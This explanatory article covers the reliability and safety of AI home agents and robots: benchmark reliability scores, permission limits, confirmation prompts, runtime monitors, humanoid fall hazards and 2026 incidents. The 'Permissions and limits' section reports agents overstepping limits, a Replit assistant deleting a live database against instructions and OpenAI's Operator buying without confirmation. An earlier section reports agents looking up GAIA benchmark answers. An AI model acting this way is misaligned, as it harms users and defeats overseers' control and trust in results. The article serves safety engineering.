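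GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.60, so its risk was about 0.038. Newer models generally broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

The severity scale would need to change for physical devices. It gives minor violations 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1, so the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. On that scale, leaving the front door unlocked all night could count the same as dimming the wrong lamp four times.

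### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's main finding is that reliability improved less than accuracy over two years of new models. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The table compares two OpenAI models, released about four months apart, on the airline tasks. Its data come from the tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

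| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety (1 − risk) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy closed 48% of its gap to a perfect score and reliability closed about 42%, so reliability improved almost as much by this measure. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability started closer to its maximum. The small decline in safety could easily be due to chance, since there were only 26 tasks.

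The finding is stronger on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker has no results yet for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models, so the gap may have changed.

The researchers have corrected the study twice. In the first version, an error in the consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task whose outcome varied across the five runs. The researchers also discovered that agents could look up GAIA's answers, partly because copies were online, and blocked the ways they knew of.

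A review of the first version on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, raises other objections. Equal weights make little sense for a bank that cares more about severe errors than about varying costs. Self-reported confidence can depend on how someone phrases the question, and a language model used to judge harm may itself be unreliable. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. The objection about weights especially matters for devices, since few people would accept a less secure lock in exchange for more predictable computing costs.

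In *New Paper*, an article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. They put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings, and doubt that language models are on course to reach it. In a home where an agent carries out 50 commands a day, 99.9% accuracy would mean an error about every 20 days, and 99.999% about one every five and a half years. An error every 20 days might be acceptable for lamps but not for a gas cooker.

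### Permissions and limits

Since agents are nowhere near that accurate on these benchmarks, their safety has to come partly from other software. Instructions to the agent are a weak protection. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents were technically able to take actions they were not supposed to take.

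A rule is much stronger if the program between the model and the devices enforces it, as a separate safety controller does for a factory robot arm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest research on small checking programs of this kind. They note that if another AI monitors the agent instead, it can have the same weaknesses as the agent.

The simplest rule is a list of permitted commands. An agent that manages the lights needs no access to the locks, and one that locks the doors at night doesn't need to be able to unlock them. But designers can't allow every "off" command, because turning off the heating in a hard frost can burst pipes or endanger a baby. They have to work out which state is safe for each device, and sometimes for each season.

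Devices can also enforce their own limits. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), which uses HomeBench, includes a sample prompt telling the model that a bedroom light's brightness can range from 0 to 100. A model may ignore a limit stated in a prompt, but a water heater with a built-in maximum temperature will not scald anyone, whatever command it receives. Built-in limits stop only extreme values. They would not stop an agent from setting the wrong room to 21 degrees, because that is an ordinary temperature.

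For that kind of error, it helps if people can undo the action. An agent can change the lighting at once, because anyone who dislikes the result can change it back. Before starting a washing machine, it could say what it is about to do and wait a minute for objections. It should also read the device's sensor afterwards, because a message that the door is locked may only mean that the agent sent the command.

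### When to ask for confirmation

The agent can ask a person before it takes an action that could do harm and can't be undone. But asking about every command can make the home less safe. Suppose an agent sends 50 commands a day, of which 2% are wrong, and three of the 50 are hazardous, such as unlocking a door or turning on the oven. If it asks about all 50, 49 of the questions on an average day concern a correct command. People will soon press "yes" without reading, much as drivers stop watching a car that rarely makes mistakes.

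| The agent asks about | Questions a day | Share of errors the person catches | Hazardous errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 50 | 5 in 10 | One every 33 days |
| Hazardous commands only | 3 | 9 in 10 | One every 167 days |

The catch rates are invented, but they show how asking less often can prevent more harm. Nobody checks the other 47 commands, though, so about one lamp or blind a day does the wrong thing until somebody corrects it.

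An agent could instead ask only when its confidence is low. This would work poorly for many models, given the discrimination scores that Rabanser and colleagues found. If an agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, asking about the fifth of commands where it is least confident catches only a fifth of the errors. The researchers suggest thresholds that also depend on how critical the task is, whether the action is reversible, and how much risk has built up during the session. The agent would then always ask before operating a lock, even when it reports that it is certain.

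If the agent misunderstood which door its owner meant, a confirmation question in its own words may repeat the mistake or hide it by asking only "Shall I go ahead?". The program that sends the command can instead write the question from the command, so that the owner reads "Unlock the back door?" and notices that she asked for the garage.

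## Robots controlled by general-purpose learned models

A household agent chooses from a fixed list of commands, so an ordinary program can check each one before it reaches a device. Nobody can write such a list for a robot arm that folds laundry, because every shirt lies differently and the arm needs new motor commands tens of times a second. Developers increasingly control such robots with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into arm movements.

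*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers build these models. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web what objects such as sleeves are. They then teach it how to move those objects by training it on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person steering by remote control. Physical Intelligence's π0 model learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings. Newer models also learn from videos of people and from robots' own attempts.

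At each moment t, the model estimates

π(A_t | images, instruction, joint positions), with A_t = [a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)]

which is the probability of each possible sequence of the next H movements, given what the robot's sensors report. The robot then carries out a likely sequence, or *chunk*. Chunks are necessary because large models compute only a few times a second, too slowly to issue every motor command separately. But they also delay the robot's reactions. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and finishes each one-second chunk before using a new image, it can travel half a metre before it responds to a hand in its path. Many models also generate a movement piece by piece, as a chatbot generates words, and *ActionFlow* (2025) points out that the delay then grows with the number of pieces.

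General-purpose language models can now control a robot arm too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can specify the gripper's exact positions, but it pauses for seconds between movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Some researchers interviewed for the article expect such models to replace specialised ones, while others think they will stay too slow and too large to run on board a robot.

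Most VLAs use only the current images. If a toddler crawls behind a sofa, a robot controlled by one has no information that anyone is there. Waymo's cars similarly lost a police officer's command once he was out of view. Adding memory is hard because long histories are slow to process and the model can learn to rely on irrelevant details in them.

### Where errors enter

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf. The cameras may miss the edge of a glass shelf, or the person may have meant a different cup. The gripper may close a centimetre too far to the left. The cup may also tip over, and the robot may never have learned what to do then.

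Robots that learn only from demonstrations are particularly prone to that last kind of error, a failure to recover. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes the same process over long periods of operation, as objects drift from their usual starting positions until someone has to reset them.

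A robot is much more likely to complete a long task if it can recover from slips. If each of 100 movements has a 0.5% chance of a slip and every slip ruins the task, the robot succeeds 61% of the time. If it can recover from four in five slips, it succeeds 90% of the time at the same slip rate.

Physical Intelligence uses a method called Recap to teach robots to recover from mistakes. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then attempts the task under the supervision of an expert, who takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows how to correct it. After that, it practises alone. A second model, the *value function*, learns to predict from each moment of a recording how close the robot is to finishing. Actions are labelled good or bad depending on whether they raise or lower this prediction, so training can trace a failure to the moment that caused it. For example, an arm may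 fail to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle several seconds earlier. The main model trains on all the labelled actions, and in use it receives an instruction to produce good ones.

A success rate doesn't measure how much difficulty a robot had completing its tasks. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten robot-control programs on 400 simulated household tasks. Two succeeded 56.3% and 55.8% of the time, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to recover from disruptions. That extra work can be dangerous near people, because failed grasps and changes of plan add movements that people nearby don't expect.

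### Results on real robots

Physical Intelligence ran a robot trained with Recap that made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Other robots folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. The company reports success rates above 90% and says that practice at least halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. It didn't state in its announcement how many trials the rates are based on. A long run without interruption also doesn't rule out frequent failures, because a robot that spoils one drink in ten can pour it away and start again.

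Customers have also published some results. In an article by Physical Intelligence (2026), the robot maker Ultra says that one of its robots packed orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If autonomy means the share of time without human control, staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If each intervention took 30 seconds, staff intervened about every 14 minutes. Weave, which folds laundry for businesses, reports that adding its own recordings to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. Both companies rely on remote staff to intervene, so their robots' results include human help, as do those of a driverless taxi fleet.

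The independent results are weaker. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on the same robot arm, which moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm by remote control. *Nebius Build Berlin* (Arkhangelsky, 2026), a set of slides about the same benchmark, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists. At that rate, a robot would need help about 120 times in an eight-hour shift. The gap between this and Ultra's result doesn't show which models are better, because Ultra's robot was trained for its particular job and the two tests may count help differently.

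Unfamiliar homes are harder still. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that robots running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the whole task was finished. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. The improvement is large, but a robot that leaves almost half of its chores unfinished will also leave things where people can trip over them.

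### What 19 successes in 20 trials prove

Robot tests are small because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that there were usually 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none gave confidence intervals.

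Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate p at which a result this good would have only a 2.5% chance:

p^20 + 20p^19(1 − p) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.75

The upper end, calculated the same way, is about 99.9%. The robot may therefore fail as often as once in four attempts or as rarely as once in 800. With 380 successes in 400 trials, also a 95% success rate, the interval narrows to about 92% to 97%.

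Comparisons between models are even less certain. If one model succeeds 19 times in 20 and another 16 times, that is weak evidence that the first is better. Two equally good models would split the five failures at least this unevenly about a third of the time by chance. A small test can reveal a larger difference. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports an experiment in which robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. New control software raised successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 with the same AI model. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time.

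Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long every item takes. Suppose one model places 80% of items within 10 seconds and never places the rest, while another places 50% within 10 seconds and 98% within a minute. The first model does better under a 10-second limit, and the second does better under a one-minute limit. Comparing the full curves of items placed over time distinguished some pairs of models after 25 to 30 runs per object, with many placements in each run. He estimates that comparing success rates alone would take 600 to 1,500 runs to detect a difference of five percentage points. His test still could not distinguish the two best models.

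The tests were also blinded. The staff did not know which model was controlling the arm, so they could not favour one by placing objects more conveniently. Arkhangelskiy considers a Toyota Research Institute study the most rigorous earlier evaluation, with 50 to 200 blinded trials per model in each condition. Such tests are rare for the leading commercial models. Understanding Robots finds almost no independent evaluation of the top American models, so the public must rely mostly on the companies' videos and blog posts.

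### When the scene changes

LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks, has become too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Kadam and Parsa report that a better training recipe raised one model's average score on it from 76.5% to 97.1%. They also review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. If a bowl stands in nearly the same place in training and testing, a model can score well by learning a fixed movement towards that place, which would fail if the bowl were moved by 20 cm.

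A useful test changes one condition at a time and compares the scores before and after. When something blocked a camera in Arkhangelsky's tests, the score of NVIDIA's GR00T fell by 22 percentage points, while the score of OpenPI, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, fell by only 6. The two models were statistically indistinguishable in the PhAIL comparison, so a buyer who looked only at the main ranking would miss this difference. The same approach works for lighting, camera angle and the wording of instructions. Asking for a different object in the same scene is just as important, because an arm that reaches for the cup whatever the person says may not be using the instruction.

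Some changes are hard to anticipate. *Understanding Robots* mentions a robot that walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, the robotics researcher Ransalu Senanayake describes self-driving cars that go wrong when someone puts an object in the middle of a traffic cone. A person would still recognize the cone, but the model has no similar example to draw on.

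Broader training data helps with part of this problem. Kadam and Parsa cite experiments on π0.5 in which recordings from other robots and places were important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Recognising a hazard

A robot can have the right information about a danger and still cause harm. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot. The models had trouble grasping objects, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. In a separate experiment, the company gave models a dish to handle and told them that it was fragile. Seven broke it at least once, according to Laurente-Ticong, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest overall score in the main test. The models would probably have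 done much better on a written quiz about fragile dishes, so tests of physical common sense need to include the movement.

The danger often depends more on the situation than on the command. An engineer recalls in the Semiconductor Engineering article that in 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger because he had not moved his hand away before the robot made its move. The move was legal and would otherwise have been harmless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can judge whether an action is acceptable from the command alone.

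A hazard test also has to include harmless requests, because a robot that refuses to touch any knife would score perfectly on a list of dangerous requests but be useless in a kitchen. If the test only counts completed tasks, a robot that finishes one by swinging a pan over someone's head is still credited with a success. The paper therefore recommends scoring safe and unsafe successes separately.

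### Testing against a written specification

In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) argue that test scenarios should come from a checked specification of what the robot must and must not do. "Do not harm humans" is too vague to test. A usable rule might be that a blade moves no faster than 10 cm per second while anyone's hand is within 50 cm of it. A program can check this rule against the recorded positions throughout a run, so it also catches violations in runs that end well.

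The engineers then list the conditions that could matter. A kitchen robot might face 6 objects, 5 positions of a person, 5 camera angles, 4 kinds of lighting and 10 wordings of the request. Testing every combination would take 6,000 runs, or about eight weeks at Pantograph's pace. But 60 well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions at least once, such as every object with every wording, in little more than half a day.

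Testing only pairs of conditions misses accidents that need three things to go wrong together, as happened when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Engineers can test many more combinations in a simulator, but the simulator's assumptions may be wrong. Fetch Robotics once tested warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this had a huge effect on how well the software performed, according to Understanding Robots.

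Language models can generate test scenarios that engineers would not think of, but Zheng and colleagues warn that some are impossible. They recommend checking each scenario against physical rules and measuring coverage by the objects, positions and interactions in the tests. An older measure, the share of a network's artificial neurons that a test activates, is a poor indicator of whether the test finds faults.

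In *formal verification*, researchers go further and try to prove that a rule holds in every case the mathematics covers. This is infeasible for a whole VLA, partly because nobody can write "a child's hand" as a formula over millions of pixels. Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the proof between components. For example, if the perception system locates people to within 10 cm and the motion planner always keeps the arm at least 50 cm from their estimated positions, the arm stays at least 40 cm from every person. If steam from a pot raises the perception error to 60 cm, the proof about the planner remains correct, but the arm may hit somebody.

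### Monitoring during operation

Because such assumptions can fail without warning, a robot also needs a monitor that checks for unfamiliar conditions while it works. One common design converts each camera image into a list of numbers summarising its content, then measures the distance to the nearest images from training. A large distance suggests that the scene is new. Another design has the model generate several movements for the same moment and measures how much they differ. A third tracks progress using a value function like the one in Recap, whose estimate stays flat when the robot makes no progress. Such a monitor could stop an arm that keeps pushing at a jammed drawer.

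Choosing when to raise an alarm is the difficult part. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal images would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can instead set the threshold so that, say, only 5% of normal runs ever trigger an alarm. The table shows what happens over 1,000 tasks if such a monitor also catches 80% of failures.

| Robot's failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
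|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |

As the robot improves, most of the monitor's alarms become false, so staff have less reason to take each one seriously. The monitor then needs either a stricter alarm threshold, which catches fewer failures, or a better way to tell failures from normal runs.

Because the monitor detects unfamiliarity rather than danger, it can raise an alarm over a harmless new tablecloth and miss a knife next to a child's hand in a kitchen that resembles the training data. After an alarm, the robot still needs a suitable fallback, such as slowing down, calling for help or handing control to a simpler program. Stopping on the spot is a poor choice if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap.

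Monitoring and fallbacks also have to work without a network connection. Most of the early users described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) ran their models on remote servers, and some had connection problems.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that never asks for guidance will sometimes make mistakes, such as fetching the wrong knife, but asking about every movement would make it useless. *Conformal prediction*, one of the techniques Zheng and colleagues list for handling uncertainty, gives a rule for when to ask. It requires a model that assigns a probability to each of several possible actions, but those probabilities do not have to be accurate.

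The engineers first collect n example requests and have people mark the correct action for each. They note the probability that the model gave to the correct action and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. To include the correct action at least 1 − α of the time, they take as their threshold the probability in place

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 examples and a target of 90%, k is 18. Suppose the three lowest probabilities in the ranking are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.12. The 18th highest is 0.20, so from now on the robot considers every action with a probability of at least 0.20. It acts if there is exactly one such action and asks if there are several or none.

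Now someone says "Pass me the knife", and the model produces these probabilities.

| Possible action | Probability | At least 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the butter knife | 0.55 | Yes |
| Pass the chef's knife | 0.31 | Yes |
| Pass the peeler | 0.09 | No |
| Pass the scissors | 0.05 | No |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks which knife the person wants. If the chef's knife were in the dishwasher and the butter knife had a probability of 0.90, the robot would pass the butter knife without asking.

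The guarantee comes from ranking the new request together with the 19 examples. If the new request is of the same kind as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The robot leaves out the correct action only if the new request takes one of the bottom two places, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

This argument assumes that new requests resemble the examples. A robot calibrated in one family's kitchen has no guarantee in another's, where people use different words and own different knives, and a software update can also invalidate the threshold. The argument also assumes that the correct action is among the options and that the person answers the robot's question correctly. For a task with ten steps, a 90% guarantee on each step is far too weak. A 99% guarantee on each step is enough for 90% overall, because the ten chances of an error add up to at most 10%.

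The guarantee is also an average over all requests, including those where the robot asks. If it acts alone on 60% of requests, up to one in six of those actions could be wrong, because the permitted errors (10% of all requests) could all fall among them. More seriously, if requests involving something hazardous make up less than 10% of the total, the robot could leave out the correct action in every one of them without breaking the guarantee. Engineers can deal with this by calibrating hazardous requests separately, but a 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 examples of them. With fewer, the robot would have to ask every time.

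### Whether more data and practice will be enough

Many developers expect robots to become reliable mainly through more data and practice. Physical Intelligence says its partners' robots improved in the same way across widely different tasks, with developers choosing new training data based on where the robot had failed. Ultra saw a clear improvement with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's models. Physical Intelligence says that one general model, π0.7, now matches the speed and robustness of its earlier specialist models, and attributes the new model's versatility to broad and varied data. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, and claims to have found the first true scaling law in robotics, a predictable gain in performance from more data.

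This argument is strong for common failures. If a robot fails at 10% of its tasks and each round of practice halves that rate, it needs about seven rounds to get below one failure in 1,000. If the trend continued, it would reach one in a million after 17 rounds.

Learning from recorded data works less well for rare hazards. Suppose a child reaches under a robot's knife once in 10,000 hours of kitchen work. At that rate, a dataset the size of π0's would contain one such moment on average, but it probably contains none because people who record demonstrations keep children away. A million hours of video of ordinary family life might contain about 100. But the videos would show how people react, and a robot may need to move differently because its arms and reflexes aren't human. Learning by practice has a more basic limit, because nobody can let a robot injure people while it learns. It can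 spoil a thousand drinks, but it has to use a simulator or dummies to learn how to avoid scalding customers.

Showing that practice has worked is even harder. If the espresso robot injured nobody during its 18-hour day, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above one every six hours. To show by operation alone that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, its makers would need 3 million hours without an injury. That would take 1,000 robots about a year at 3,000 hours each.

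*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats capability and safety as separate requirements because a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures. In this view, some limits should hold whatever the model has learned, and a separate safety function can enforce limits on speed and force without any training data. Defenders of learning can reply that such limits cover only the dangers someone specified in advance. A force limit won't stop a robot from giving a guest with a nut allergy a biscuit containing nuts, and a rule against handing over food would defeat the robot's purpose. The robot has to recognise hazards like this one, so better training is part of the protection. But engineers can set a maximum speed now for moving a knife near a hand, and raise it later if the evidence supports it.

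## Humanoid robots and the problem of stopping safely

A safety controller can enforce a speed limit on a factory arm by cutting its power, because the brakes then hold the arm still. But cutting power to a two-legged robot could make it fall on the person the controller was protecting.

A robot can stand still without toppling only while its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. A walking robot repeatedly leaves that position and catches itself with the next step, so its motors have to keep working. Locking the joints does not reliably prevent a fall. Designers must assume that a humanoid's locked pose is unstable, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE (Prather and Keller, 2025).

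### How hard a humanoid falls

Take a robot that weighs 80 kg and is 1.7 metres tall, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If it falls flat, gravity releases

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

To estimate how fast the head is moving when it lands, treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod of length L that pivots at the feet. The energy released, mgL/2, becomes rotational energy, ½ × (mL²/3) × ω², where ω is the speed of rotation. The speed of the head is therefore

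v = ωL = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.8 metres per second. The fall takes about 1.2 seconds from a starting lean of 5 degrees.

The rod model assumes that the robot starts at rest, its feet do not slip, nothing bends and no arm breaks the fall. It also puts the centre of mass at 0.85 metres instead of 0.9. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would slow the head and bring it down closer to the feet. The robot would hit someone standing nearby before it reached full speed. In the model, it strikes the head of a one-metre-tall child standing 1.4 metres away at about 4.5 metres per second.

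Even so, the falling robot carries far more energy than the contacts that factory standards allow. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 0.47 metres per second carries about 0.45 joules, roughly 1/1,600 of the falling robot's energy, although a person would rarely absorb all the energy of a fall. Limiting the force of the robot's arms would not help, because gravity supplies the force in a fall.

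The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 1.63 metres tall and weighs 66 kg. Digit 5, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is much heavier at 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it had the same proportions as the 80 kg robot, it would release about 1,200 joules in a fall.

### Where humanoids work in late 2026

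Agility's robots began paid work at a GXO warehouse in Atlanta in 2024 and have since worked more than 65,000 hours in North American warehouses and factories, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). Amazon, the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories have also tested or deployed them. At one car-parts factory, the robots work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, the first model it says can share a floor with people. The first customers will get it in 2027. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months.

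The public often meets humanoids without any such barrier, so a child watching one dance may have less protection than a trained factory worker. Humanoids have handed out snacks and shaken hands at a Chicago trade fair, and a shop in the Russian city of Saratov used one to attract customers. Figure has tested its robots in 30 homes. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that humanoids in China are moving quickly into home companionship, elderly care and childcare.

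### Incidents in 2026

Around the beginning of June, a humanoid performing martial arts at a public show in Xinjiang, China, kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) reports that the robot was presumably a Unitree G1 and that, according to the local press, the child was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". If so, a more reliable robot would also have kicked the child. A rope keeping spectators a few metres away would have prevented the injury.

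*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall in August while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. A fall can therefore create an electrical hazard as well as a mechanical one.

Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* reports that in September another robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. If he could stop the robot only with the remote control, the kick that endangered him also left him unable to stop it. The article also reports that the robot in the Saratov shop made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. It is unclear from the video whether that robot was reacting to the push, running a stored routine or following a remote operator.

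Soon after the child was kicked, makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. No independent body has confirmed this.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure AI's head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that he had warned executives its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations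 are false.

By late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either account, and the parties do not appear to have settled. Some of the claims are easy to check in principle. An engineer could measure the force of the robot's arm with the instruments integrators already use on factory arms, and the company's records should show what happened to the refrigerator. It is harder to establish whether Figure dismissed Gruendel for his warnings, and the answer would not settle how dangerous the robots are.

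### The missing hours of use

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for humanoids from these incidents. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but not how long they ran or how close they were to people. If each had run for 5 hours near people without a serious injury, the upper bound under the 3/n rule would be one serious injury per 67,000 hours. With 100 hours each, it would be one per 1.3 million hours.

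Agility's 65,000 hours is one of the few published figures. Even if nobody was seriously hurt in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is one serious injury per 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. Hours spent inside a cage are also weak evidence of the risk outside it. A more useful record would include the number of falls per hour of walking, counting those that hit nobody, and how often a person was within reach. Falls are probably much more common than injuries, so engineers could learn from them sooner.

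### A failure analysis of a walking robot

A short *failure modes and effects analysis* of a two-legged robot might look like this.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knee stops responding | Broken gear, overheated motor | The leg buckles or locks, and the robot may fall | The joint's position no longer matches the command | Step onto the other leg, or crouch |
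| Main power fails | Loose connector, battery fault | Every joint goes limp | The voltage drops | A reserve supply that lasts long enough to sit down |
| The balance estimate is wrong | Faulty motion sensor, slipping foot | The robot corrects a lean that does not exist and throws itself over | Motion sensors, joint angles and foot pressure disagree | Ignore the faulty sensor, or sit down early |
| The network link drops | Wi-Fi gap, server fault | The robot loses instructions, outside sensors and any remote stop | A regular signal fails to arrive | Balance using onboard computers, then sit down |

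To decide what to fix first, engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. The scores below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| Power | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Balance estimate | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Network, if the robot sits down | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
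| Network, if the robot cuts its power | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |

The balance estimate comes first because a robot with a wrong estimate may not detect the problem until it is falling. A lost network signal is a nuisance if the robot's fallback is to sit down, but dangerous if the fallback is to switch off. Power failure gets a low score only because it is rare, so it needs separate attention.

Analysing failures separately also misses cases where they share a cause. A robot can respond to a broken knee by crouching, but it needs a correct balance estimate to do so without tipping over. A hard knock could damage both the knee and the motion sensor used for that estimate, leaving the robot unable to crouch safely.

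### Collapsing under control

Prather and Keller sketch five levels of response to an emergency stop or fault. At level 0 the robot cuts all power, and at level 1 it applies its brakes. At level 2 it curls up, regardless of its surroundings, to reduce the area it endangers. At level 3 it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state, ideally with enough reserve power to do so after the main supply fails. At level 4 it always moves so that it would not hit anyone if it suddenly collapsed, for example by never leaning towards a person.

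The reserve supply can be small. If sitting down takes two seconds and the motors draw 2 kilowatts, the robot needs 4,000 joules, or about 1.1 watt-hours, less than a tenth of what a typical phone battery holds. It is harder to keep the fault that disabled the main battery from also disabling the reserve.

Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses straight down onto itself. The robot has to decide quickly, because even in free fall its hips would take about 0.3 seconds to drop half a metre, out of the 1.2 seconds available in the rod model. It could collapse when a single step would have saved it, or wait too long and fall at full length. A vertical collapse also endangers anything directly beneath the robot, such as a toddler or a pet.

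Digit 5 steps aside or stands still when someone is at a distance, and may sit as a precaution if that person comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Once it is sitting stably, it cannot fall far if its power fails. But if sitting takes two seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start early. If 60 people pass each hour and the robot spends ten seconds sitting and standing up again for each one, it loses a sixth of its working time.

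### Wheels, weight and touch

A wide wheeled base removes most of the fall hazard, but any robot tips if it brakes hard enough. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robots, but its co-founder's claim that they "will not fall" is too strong. If the wheels extend 0.3 metres in front of the centre of mass, a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high starts to tip at a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 metres raises that limit to 7.4 metres per second squared. A heavy box held at arm's length reduces the margin. A wheeled robot also generally can't climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons for giving a robot legs.

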